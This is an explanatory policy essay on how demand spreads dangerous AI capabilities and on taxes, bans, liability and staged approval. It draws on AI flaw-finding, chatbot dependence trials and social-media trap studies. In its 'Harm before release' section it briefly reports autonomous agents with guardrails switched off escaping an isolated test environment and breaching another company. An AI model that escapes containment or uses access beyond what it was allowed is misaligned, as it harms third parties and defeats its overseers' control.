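# Restraining an AI technology that users and businesses actively want

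## What does it mean for demand to spread a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm, even if it also has ordinary uses. Examples include finding exploitable flaws in software and giving expert help with virology. Many such capabilities spread because people and firms buy a model for its useful abilities, sellers compete to improve it, and the dangerous uses come with the useful ones. Governments can try to slow this by taxing the product, restricting who may have it, mandating how its makers design it, or holding them liable for the harm it causes. They have long used all four on products such as tobacco, alcohol, cars and medicines. As with those products, restraints on AI mostly affect customers who have done nothing wrong.

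### AI that finds software flaws

On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws. Either flaw let an attacker without a password run code on almost any server using PHP, and both were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, during an audit OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the flaws weeks later using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

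If two friendly teams can find the same security flaw within weeks, an unfriendly third team probably can too, and everyone involved acted on that assumption. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work by maintainers, researchers and security companies to prepare protections before the flaws became public. After details leaked, the EU's cyber agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline, and many sites did go offline before a fix existed. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches arrived. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) notes that one of these companies did not say who was behind the attempts or how many organisations had fallen victim. The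 defenders seem to have stayed narrowly ahead of the attackers, since by October 26 *SC Media UK* reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers.

Accounts differ on whether the audit relied on restricted models, which matters for regulation. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) describes the OpenAI programme behind the audit as giving open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that the company otherwise restricts. Calif says it used only generally available models and no special tooling. If Calif is right, a rule covering only specialised security models would not have applied to this discovery, whoever made it. Calif also says that knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model, so a novice could not yet buy the capability ready-made.

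Security researchers register publicly known flaws, such as the two in PHP, in a shared catalogue, where each gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13, compared with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. Early in the year, a forecaster told Computer Weekly to expect closer to 60,000 for 2026, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000. VulnCheck attributes the increase to AI and says researchers used it to find most of the new flaws, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

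The doubling overstates what AI did. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points to other causes, including the clearing of old backlogs and the first sustained scrutiny of many open-source projects. Epoch AI (2026), which tracks the same records, warns that reporting habits vary widely between organisations. Linux alone began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes in 2024. Figures from a single vendor avoid some of that noise. Olivier (2026) reports in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier* that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July 2026, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft's total for that month also rose nearly fivefold.

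The number of flaws discovered is a weak measure of danger, because finding and fixing a flaw makes software safer. Attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws by July, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), in which a VulnCheck researcher judges that AI has so far helped research more than attack. VulnCheck's share for all flaws has held steady at about 1.4%, but a steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws. Google's much narrower count was 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). At that pace, 2026 would end with about 210, a rise of about two thirds.

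Attackers are also getting faster. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, cited in Carrier Management (2026), put the average at 72 hours in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026. The two sets of figures cannot be measurements of the same thing, and only the downward trend they share deserves much trust.

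Google's researchers suggest, but have not proved, that attackers may be using language models less to find new flaws than to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack those who have not installed it. One example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found and that American cyber authorities flagged in February. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days.

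### Why nobody has to push it

OpenAI does promote AI tools for finding software flaws. It has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for defenders who are short of money, and says its flaw-fixing programme includes more than 30 open-source projects, among them Python and cURL. But most of the demand would remain without the subsidy, because a firm that doesn't scan its own code leaves the flaws there for someone else to find. As attackers' tools improve, defenders have more need of the same tools, and their spending funds further improvements.

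*Les géants de l'IA estiment que les cyberdéfenses actuelles ne tiendront bientôt* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic and 126 other organisations signed an open letter warning that current defences would not hold much longer against AI-driven attacks. The warning may well be correct, but some of the signatories sell both the defence and, unavoidably, the means of attack.

Security buyers are a small part of the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, and a model that can read code well enough to repair it can usually break it too. So the much larger demand for such models' other uses also spreads their ability to find security flaws. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026); ChatGPT had a little over 800 million a year earlier. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from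 650 million. In the United States, a quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53% of employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. These figures don't measure how much people would mind losing it.

Sales then help pay for the next model. A developer spends heavily on training before the first customer arrives, but serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. What customers pay above that running cost goes toward the next, larger training run. Investors and lenders supply much of the rest because they expect sales. Since the same general skill serves both purposes, an accountant who pays for help with spreadsheets is also paying, in a small way, for a model that is better at finding flaws. Restraints that reduce sales slow this cycle,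 along with its benefits. Other restraints may still reduce misuse of the current model, but they don't cut funding for the next one.

### How this differs from an adversary

Much of AI policy was designed for a different problem, in which a hostile state or a criminal wants the technology and the government tries to keep it away from them. The standard example is American export controls on advanced chips, which began in late 2022. *Mapping AI Policy*, the Institute for Law & AI's primer for lawmakers, explains that chips suit this purpose because a government can restrict a supply chain that depends on so few companies: Nvidia designs 80 to 95% of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The buyers a government shuts out live abroad and do not vote in its elections, and its own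 public loses little that it would notice.

Restricting a popular product imposes losses at home, on hospitals, small firms and students who can complain to their representatives. Customers may also be able to evade the restriction without smuggling, by switching to a foreign service or a downloaded model. Economists call this leakage, meaning that use or production moves to places and products the rule does not cover. Ordinary customers are easier for regulators to track than adversaries, though, because they are not hiding. They have accounts and billing records, and cloud companies already meter what they use.

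The two pictures overlap in practice. Chip controls also reduce a domestic seller's sales, and the Trump administration has gone back and forth on them, at one point allowing Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China.

Neither demand for a product nor its danger alone shows whether it is worth its risks. Sceptics of restraint can point out that customers are getting something they value, and that thousands of the flaws in the 2026 count are now closed. Supporters reply that buyers weigh only their own gains and losses. If a model benefits its buyer but also makes attacks on strangers easier, the strangers' losses are an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction that is not reflected in the price.

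### Three kinds of harm

*Harm from ordinary use* grows roughly in proportion to how much people use a product as intended. Companion chatbots are the usual example. Their makers design them to hold attention, and *Mapping AI Policy* describes the worry that long hours with them crowd out human relationships and deepen loneliness. If they do, doubling the hours would roughly double the harm. The harm is hard to prove because heavy use can look like addiction when it isn't, many things affect a teenager's state of mind, and often only the companies have data on how people use the product.

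*Harm from rare misuse* comes from the few users who use a widely sold capability to do harm, such as an attacker who uses a flaw-finding model on somebody else's servers. Total use is a poor guide to the total harm of this kind. If one user in a million is malicious, a service with a billion users has a thousand malicious users. A rule that drives away half the customers may not drive away half the attackers, because attackers may have more to gain from staying than other customers do.

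*Harm before release* can come from training a model or using it inside a company. According to Carrier Management, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its autonomous agents had breached Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had switched off the usual guardrails because it intended the agents to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out. Bloomberg reported that the breach took hours and would probably have taken a human weeks. A rule about sales would not have applied, because nothing was sold.

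A single capability can produce all three kinds of harm. Flaw-finding can be misused, and the Hugging Face breach showed that it can do harm before release. Its ordinary use has also burdened volunteers, without anyone intending harm. The maintainers of cURL, a data-transfer tool that a great many programs rely on, received so many reports, many from researchers using AI, that since October 26 they have handled all but the serious ones in public so that more people can help.

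### Four instruments and six places to use them

A *tax* raises the price of the product or of an input, such as computing power (compute) or tokens, the small units of text by which companies meter AI use. Buyers can still choose to buy, so the tax's effect depends on how strongly they respond to price.

An *access restriction* is a rule about who may use a product, from a total ban to an age limit or a licence. Illinois has banned AI therapy chatbots. Verified access is a narrower form that gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

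A *design mandate* is a legal requirement on how a product is built or behaves. Britain's gambling regulator requires operators to interrupt players with reminders of how long they have been playing, and *Mapping AI Policy* suggests the same rule for chatbots.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It can also prevent harm if a company changes its product because it expects to lose in court. A recent California law stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

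Each instrument has to be applied somewhere in the supply chain. *Mapping AI Policy* describes seven kinds of company and person in that chain, from the chip factory to the end user. Six points in the chain matter most for a product that spreads through demand.

| Point | What a government could do there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tax the processors that train and run large models, or limit who may buy them | Hits medical research as hard as weapons work |
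| Training | Require a licence or safety tests for very large training runs | Misses dangerous models that need little compute |
| Hosted service | Make the company running the model check its customers and cut off abusers | Customers can move to a service abroad |
| Downloadable weights | Decide whether a developer may publish a model's trained parameters | Nobody can recall the copies |
| App | Set age limits, require break reminders, forbid particular uses | Some products fall between two agencies |
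| User | Punish the person who does the harm | Anonymous and foreign users are hard to reach |

The upper rows involve few companies, which makes rules there easier to enforce, but chip sellers don't know what buyers will do with the chips. In the lower rows, a company can see how the technology is used, but it has to monitor a great many people. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download and run one without the developer's permission. Once the model is released, the developer can't check who uses it or cut off their access.

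In the PHP case, a chip rule could not have distinguished Calif's audit from a thief's search for flaws. The company hosting the model could at least have asked who wanted to search PHP for flaws, and why. *Mapping AI Policy* advises lawmakers to strengthen defenders where they can before trying to weaken attackers. That advice is awkward to apply to flaw-finding, because defenders and attackers want the same capability.

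## Do people want these products as much as their use suggests?

Economists usually judge what a product is worth to people by what they do to get it. If hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every week, it presumably does them some good, and restricting it would make them worse off. This is a sensible default, but it can fail in at least two ways. People with self-control problems use a product more than they would choose to on reflection. And in a *collective trap*, each person uses a product because others do, even though many would prefer that nobody had it.

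Researchers have measured both on social media, which has been around longer than chatbots. The evidence on AI is newer and thinner.

### Social media as a test case

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomised experiment that looked for self-control problems in the use of six platforms, run in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants who were offered temporary payments to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is a habit. Participants who were allowed to limit their own future screen time also cut their use substantially, whereas someone who already uses an app exactly as much as they want would have no reason to set such limits.

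In an economic model of habit based on these responses, self-control problems cause an estimated 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on the model being right, because nobody can observe the same people without their self-control problems. It also implies that people would choose more than two thirds of their use even without those problems.

The evidence for a collective trap comes from *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram among more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked each student how much money it would take to switch off an account for four weeks. They would later draw a dollar offer at random, and the student would receive it only if the earlier answers implied acceptance. Because the answers couldn't change the size of the offer, students had nothing to gain by overstating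 the amount they needed. A student who would take $30 but asked for $60 risked missing an offer of $45.

They then changed the question. How much would students pay, or need to be paid, for everyone taking part at their university to switch off together? Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give the average answers:

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
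|---|---|---|
| User quits, others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| User quits, and others are asked to quit too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone taking part quits (non-users' answers included) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The $55 a month in the top row is what the average user gains from using TikTok compared with being the one person who doesn't. It isn't the benefit TikTok itself provides, because other people's use is part of what makes being the only non-user so unpleasant. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

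Users disagreed a good deal about the value of these platforms. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on having the app on campus, compared with 46% of Instagram users. When asked directly, however, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. People evidently find these questions hard, so the change of sign is more reliable than the exact sums. A month off with friends may also appeal to people who would not want the app gone for good. Some of the researchers have since founded a company that organises group breaks from social media, which gives them a stake in the result.

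Still, students don't reject every app they are asked about. Only 5% preferred a world without Maps, which the researchers included as a comparison because it has no social side.

### Parents and homework

Some of the same economists have looked for a similar trap in AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. A random price again gave parents a reason to answer truthfully. They answered separately for cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. Willingness to pay was more than 60% higher in the 80% case than in the 20% case, a difference of about $11 according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026).

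The researchers also told a randomly chosen half of the parents about a field experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI scored nearly 20% lower on a maths test once they lost it. These parents came to believe, on average, that such access harms reasoning skills. They were still willing to pay about as much as before, but 57% preferred that no student use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

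The team also tested whether popularity had persuaded parents that the product was good. They told some parents in another group that 40% of local teenagers used AI, and told the rest that 80% did. The two sets of parents did not differ significantly in how they rated its quality or in their support for a ban, so social pressure is the more likely explanation.

The pressure raises demand from a low base, though. Even with 80% of other teenagers using AI, the average parent would have paid less than $30 for the $60 subscription. When parents who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI were asked why, only about 20% mentioned falling behind. That was the most common answer, and the researchers consider the figure a lower bound, but it is weaker evidence than the price data. The parents were also judging unrestricted AI. In the field experiment they read about, a tutoring version that guided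 students through a problem without giving them the solution did little or no lasting damage, so families in this trap might prefer a better product to a ban.

### Trials of chatbot dependence

Companion chatbots raise the self-control question more sharply. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large early trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

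Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people, but every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The study drew attention for finding that people who talked to the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they did not assign how long anyone talked, and a bad month can make a person both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, lists the two questions the team registered in advance, which concern voices and topics, not time spent.

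Participants also averaged only a little over five minutes of use a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The sample did not include people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of the product's own effects. They directly adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder, in five steps. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and tried to build a relationship with the user, while the coldest stayed distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks, and gave another 1,506 people a single conversation for comparison.

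Psychologists distinguish *liking* something from *wanting* it, and in addiction people can keep wanting something as they come to like it less. Something like this happened here, in a mild form. On a 100-point scale, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points) and more intention to seek AI companionship (by about the same amount). Warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. Wanting was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, not far above that of the typical model released in 2025.

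The researchers sorted people by how their answers changed over the month. They found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence. Almost twice as many, 45%, came to like it more and want it more. Warmth explains only a small part of the 23%. The pattern was about four percentage points more common with warm versions than with cold ones, or roughly one extra case for every 23 people, and some people would show it by chance. When warm versions were combined with emotional conversation, which is closer to how people use companion apps, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

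Four weeks may be too short for the worst or best effects to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. The study also did not randomly assign people to use a companion, and people whose lives are going badly may keep one for longer.

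### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious, even though the new model was better by most technical measures. Some had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and others had built their writing or work around its manner. Their complaints led OpenAI to restore it to paying subscribers within days. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

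Some of the users who protested were probably dependent on GPT-4o, but people also protest when they lose something useful, so the reaction isn't clear evidence of mass dependence. The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret. It understates how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o, because free users could no longer choose it, and with a user base as large as ChatGPT's, even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. The trial by Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o and found very little emotional dependence on average. But an average can stay low while a small minority becomes very attached, and a company that withdraws a model will hear mostly from that minority.

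### When firms adopt because their rivals do

Firms can also end up in a trap. Suppose two firms sell to the same customers, many of whom work for one or the other. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm $60. The worker then spends $80 less on the two firms' products, so each firm loses $40. The table shows how profit per job changes compared with neither firm automating.

| | Firm B keeps its workers | Firm B automates |
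|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its workers** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −$40, B: +$20 |
| **Firm A automates** | A: +$20, B: −$40 | A: −$20, B: −$20 |

Each firm is $20 better off automating, whatever the other does, so both automate and end up $20 worse off than if neither had. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

This is the simplest case of a model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In the full version there are *N* firms, and each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last. Firms then automate too much, compared with the level that would maximise their combined profit, by

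ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) / *k*

where ℓ is the spending lost per automated task and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. A monopolist (*N* = 1) bears the whole loss of spending and so doesn't over-automate. With many firms, each one feels almost none of the loss it causes. A basic income or a tax on profits would leave the excess unchanged in this model, because neither alters what a firm gains by automating one more task. A tax on each automated task would alter it. In the two-firm example, $40 per task would be enough to stop both.

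The result depends heavily on ℓ, which is the part of the wage that a laid-off worker does not recover through a new job or benefits, multiplied by the share of income that workers spend in the industry. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, ℓ would turn negative and firms would automate too *little*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas correctly argue that past layoffs caused large and lasting losses of earnings, but forecasts for AI vary enormously. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment traces the disagreement to unknowns such as how fast AI improves and how well firms and workers adapt. The basic model also holds wages fixed and assumes that owners spend none of their gains in the industry. Relaxing these assumptions shrinks the problem, but usually does not remove it.

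The stark version of the trap also holds only if the lost spending exceeds the saving. If AI in the two-firm example became cheaper, so that it saved $90 per job, both firms would automate and be $10 better off, though their former workers would not benefit. With the paper's own illustrative numbers, AI saves 70% of the wage and each layoff costs the industry only 35% of it, so owners in the two-firm game gain comfortably. Firms still over-automate at those numbers, but only because some tasks are hard to automate and firms go on to automate ones where doing so is barely profitable. With very many firms, they automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits and end up with the same profits as if none had automated.

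The paper describes a vulnerability and doesn't claim that the trap is already occurring. It suggests looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs as a sign of the trap, since a cost-saving technology would normally raise profits.

### The case for taking demand at face value

Much of the demand for AI surely reflects real gains. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research finding that AI greatly increases productivity, and their argument depends on firms saving money. A programmer who uses a model to fix a bug is not obviously trapped into using it. Even companion chatbots can help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session over a week, and on most days less lonely than people who had no chatbot. Participants also underestimated how much the chatbot would help them, while critics of these products would expect them to overestimate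 it.

Restricting a product for its users' own good therefore requires evidence about that product. Results for TikTok didn't carry over to Maps, and they may not carry over to a coding assistant. Even for TikTok, the researchers who found the trap doubt that a ban for adults makes sense, because many students in their sample did want the app.

If demand reflects real benefit, restricting a product makes users worse off by roughly the amount they would have paid to keep it, and only harm to others can justify the restriction. Self-control problems make that loss smaller, because a restriction then prevents some use that people would rather have avoided. But a rule that cuts use by a third won't necessarily cut the use people regret, so tools that let people limit themselves look better than a blunt cap.

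In a collective trap, where people use a product because others do, self-imposed limits don't help much, since a person who quits alone is left out while others keep using it. A rule for everyone could make even users better off if enough of them follow it. Teenagers surveyed by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, wanted two out of three of their peers to comply with a ban before they would.

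These arguments apply most directly to harm from ordinary use. They matter much less for rare misuse, where the case for restraint rests on harm to strangers and holds even if every customer is perfectly rational. Flaw-finding models are something of a trap too, since firms need them partly because attackers have them. But while the students could all switch off TikTok together, attackers won't join an agreement to stop looking for flaws. If only law-abiding firms gave up these tools, they would be worse off than before.

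## When does economic theory favour a tax, a ban or staged approval?

Economists tend to favour a tax when each extra unit of a product does about as much harm as the last, and a fixed limit when harm rises steeply past some point. They find a ban hardest to justify when buyers barely respond to price and sellers can hide. Staged approval, in which a regulator allows a small release before deciding on a full one, suits a product whose harm nobody can estimate yet, as long as the regulator can still withdraw the product. Much of this theory comes from work on pollution and illegal drugs, and some of its assumptions are wrong for AI.

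### Taxes and limits

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax on pollution in 1920, and the idea dominated economists' thinking about the problem for half a century, according to *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018). A Pigouvian tax equals the external cost of one more unit of an activity. If a tonne of smoke does $20 of damage, a $20 tax leads a factory to clean up every tonne it can clean for less than that and pay the tax on the rest. The government doesn't need to know which tonnes those are, but it does need a good estimate of the damage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax that is too low leaves part of the harm unpriced.

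A government that knew every factory's costs could get the same result from a limit, by issuing just enough tradable permits for their price to settle at $20. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the two stop being equivalent once the government has to guess at costs. With a tax, it controls what firms will pay to avoid the last unit of harm, but not how much harm they avoid. With a limit, it controls the amount and not the cost. The expected advantage of the tax over the limit is approximately

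Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / 2C″²

where σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of one more unit of restraint, C″ is how fast that cost rises as firms restrain themselves further, and B″ is how fast the benefit changes. B″ is negative, since the first cuts prevent the worst harm. The tax is better when Δ is positive, which happens when the cost of restraint changes faster than its benefit.

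Suppose the first unit of restraint costs firms $1, the second $2 and so on, and the government wants 100 units. It can tax firms $100 for each unit they don't carry out, or order them to carry out 100. If every unit turns out to cost $10 more than the government expected, firms facing the tax stop at 90 units, while firms under the order still carry out all 100. The best amount is between the two and depends on how quickly harm grows as firms fall short.

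| | Harm per unit grows by $0.50 with each unit missed | Harm per unit grows by $3 with each unit missed |
|---|---|---|
| Best restraint at the true cost | 93.3 units | 97.5 units |
| Loss from the tax (90 units) | $8 | $113 |
| Loss from the limit (100 units) | $33 | $13 |

The tax is better by $25 in the first case and worse by $100 in the second, which matches the formula with σ = 10.

Kaplow and Shavell (1997), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, reply that taxes do badly here only because Weitzman holds the tax rate fixed. If the rate rose with the harm, or the government corrected it after learning it was wrong, a tax would be better than quantity regulation in both cases. They think real governments could do this, and they may be right about pollution, but if the harm is a single catastrophe, the correction comes too late.

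Harm from ordinary use, such as any loneliness that companion chatbots cause, rises roughly in step with use, so a tax looks better. Economists have reached the same conclusion about carbon dioxide, because a few years' emissions add little to the stock already in the air. Training ever larger models looks more like a case where harm rises steeply, which favours a limit on quantity, if one more step at some point would give a model a catastrophic capability. Uncertainty about the overall level of harm doesn't favour either instrument in Weitzman's formula, but the government has to know roughly how steeply the harm rises, and nobody knows that for AI. It could hedge by combining a tax with a ceiling on quantity, which Weitzman (2018) notes should do better than either alone.

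### What a ban costs

Weitzman left out enforcement costs. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) added them in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, with drugs as their main example. Enforcement raises sellers' costs because they lose shipments, go to prison and spend money on avoiding detection. If sellers compete and every unit costs the same to supply, they pass the full increase on to buyers.

How far buyers then cut back depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage change in quantity when the price rises by one percent. Spending is price times quantity, so for small changes its percentage change is the sum of theirs. The price changes by the same percentage as unit cost, and the quantity by *e* times that percentage, which gives

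change in spending = (1 + *e*) × change in unit cost

Studies of illegal drugs put *e* at around −0.5, though the estimates vary a good deal. At that value, a 10% rise in costs cuts use by 5% and raises spending by about 5%. Competing sellers make no profit on average, so all the extra spending goes on the costs of supplying drugs illegally, and the drug trade uses about 5% more resources. A tax that raised the price by 10% would cut use just as much, but the extra money would go to the government and production costs would fall by 5%.

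So even if police and courts cost nothing, enforcement has to prevent a lot of harm to be worthwhile. Call the value to society of one more unit *V*. It equals what the unit is worth to the buyer, which the price *P* measures, minus the harm to others. Cutting use by one unit loses *V* and reduces suppliers' total costs by *P*(1 + 1/*e*), which is negative when demand is inelastic (when *e* is between 0 and −1). The break-even point is therefore

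*V*/*P* = 1 + 1/*e*

| Elasticity | Enforcement pays only if the value to society is below | Equivalent harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −100% of the price | More than 200% of the price |
| −1.1 | 9% of the price | More than 91% of the price |
| −1.5 | 33% of the price | More than 67% of the price |

A costless tax, by comparison, is worth having if there is any harm to others. Becker and colleagues also describe cases in which a government should either leave the market alone or crack down hard enough to eliminate it, because anything in between is worse.

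Becker and colleagues also argue that a tax can reduce use by more than a ban. Suppose a product costs $10 to make legally, and the best possible ban pushes its street price to $50. The government could instead legalise it, set the tax just under $40, and threaten untaxed sellers with the same penalties as under the ban. Legal sellers would then undercut illegal ones, leaving few illegal sellers to punish. The government could raise the tax further, as long as it also raised the penalties. This only works if legalising the product doesn't make people want it much more, and Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence on this is unclear.

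The economists Glaeser and Shleifer argued in 2001 that limits can be easier to police than taxes. If the law forbids a product, finding it is usually enough to prove an offence, whereas proving that somebody didn't pay tax on it takes more work. Anyone walking past can see a shop selling liquor on a Sunday, but not whether the shop paid a Sunday surcharge. Becker and colleagues reply that this overlooks the cost of finding and punishing illegal producers. The disagreement is about how visible violations are, which differs between products.

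### Drugs and AI models

Unlike drug sellers, who are numerous and practised at hiding, the leading AI developers are few, well known and dependent on enormous data centres. Most would probably comply with a ban on selling a product, so the waste that Becker and colleagues worry about would be small. Limits on training may also be fairly easy to police. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites research suggesting that regulators can detect and monitor compute. Having few developers also makes a tax less attractive. Weitzman found that taxes do better as the number of independent producers grows, because a single rate leads those who can cut back most cheaply to do most of the cutting. This advantage would be small among a handful of companies with similar methods and costs.

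The cost of training causes a different problem. Becker and colleagues assume that each unit costs the same to supply, but AI developers spend heavily before the first sale. A tax on use might therefore have no effect on a developer's plans until it made the next training run unprofitable, and then lead the developer to cancel the run. Weitzman warned that with increasing returns to scale there may be no price at which firms choose a particular level of output. A government that wanted somewhat smaller training runs would do better to limit their size directly than to search for the right tax rate.

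Open-weight models weaken both taxes and bans. Copying them is nearly free and hard to police, so threats of punishment can't raise the price very far. A tax on the hosted version can't either, because customers can switch to a copy. A ban in these conditions would fail because people could ignore it at little expense, but unlike the war on drugs, it would not draw vast resources into an illegal trade. But running a large model still takes expensive hardware, which gives regulators some leverage over heavy users.

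The most important difference is that so few uses are dangerous. Suppose one of a service's million users does $10 million of damage with it, an average external cost of $10 per user. A $10 tax on everyone would raise enough to cover the damage but prevent almost none of it, because the attacker would pay the $10. A proper Pigouvian tax would charge the attacker $10 million and everyone else nothing, but nobody knows in advance who the attacker is. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data centres' electricity, carbon emissions and computing operations as possible things to tax, and these are even less closely tied to the danger.

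A ban on the same service would stop one person by taking the product away from 999,999 others. If those others value it at more than about $10 each above what they pay, the ban does more harm than good, even if it works perfectly. The theory therefore gives little support to using a tax or a ban against rare misuse, unless the possible damage is enormous. If one user in a million could do $10 billion of damage, the break-even value would be $10,000 each, and a ban would be much easier to defend. Measured elasticities of AI demand don't settle the matter, because they describe the average customer and the answer depends on how attackers respond.

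### Testing before full release

So far the government has had a rough idea of the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines what it should do when it has to find out the harm and the developer disagrees with it about the danger. The paper models a single developer over two periods. In the first, the developer can sell to everybody or to a small test group, and selling to more people makes it more likely that everyone learns how harmful the product is. In the second, the developer either releases the product fully or withdraws it.

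The developer bears the harm only as one member of the public, so without regulation it releases some products that do more harm than good. It is also more optimistic than the rest of society, and nobody else can observe what it believes.

This hidden optimism is why the taxes fail. Suppose the regulator charges the developer for whatever harm occurs, much as a court would under liability. If both expected the same harm, the developer would make the right decisions. But if the regulator expects $100 million of damage and the developer expects $20 million, the developer plans for a bill one fifth the size the regulator expects and releases too much. The regulator could charge in advance using its own estimate, with a correction for the developer's optimism, but developers would then understate their optimism to pay less. A simple tax per licence can still block a harmful full release by taking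 all the revenue, but it can't get developers with different beliefs to choose the right size of test.

In this model, controlling the number of users directly gives the best achievable result. If a user's benefit exceeds the expected harm to everyone, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it caps the size of the test group, looks at the results, and then approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. The policy also works when the developer could not afford to pay for all the damage. Charging the developer afterwards fails in that case, even if the regulator and developer agree about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax confiscating the revenue of anyone who chose the wrong number of users would work equally well, but such a tax is effectively a limit on the number of users.

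The best size for the test group is

κ × (αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

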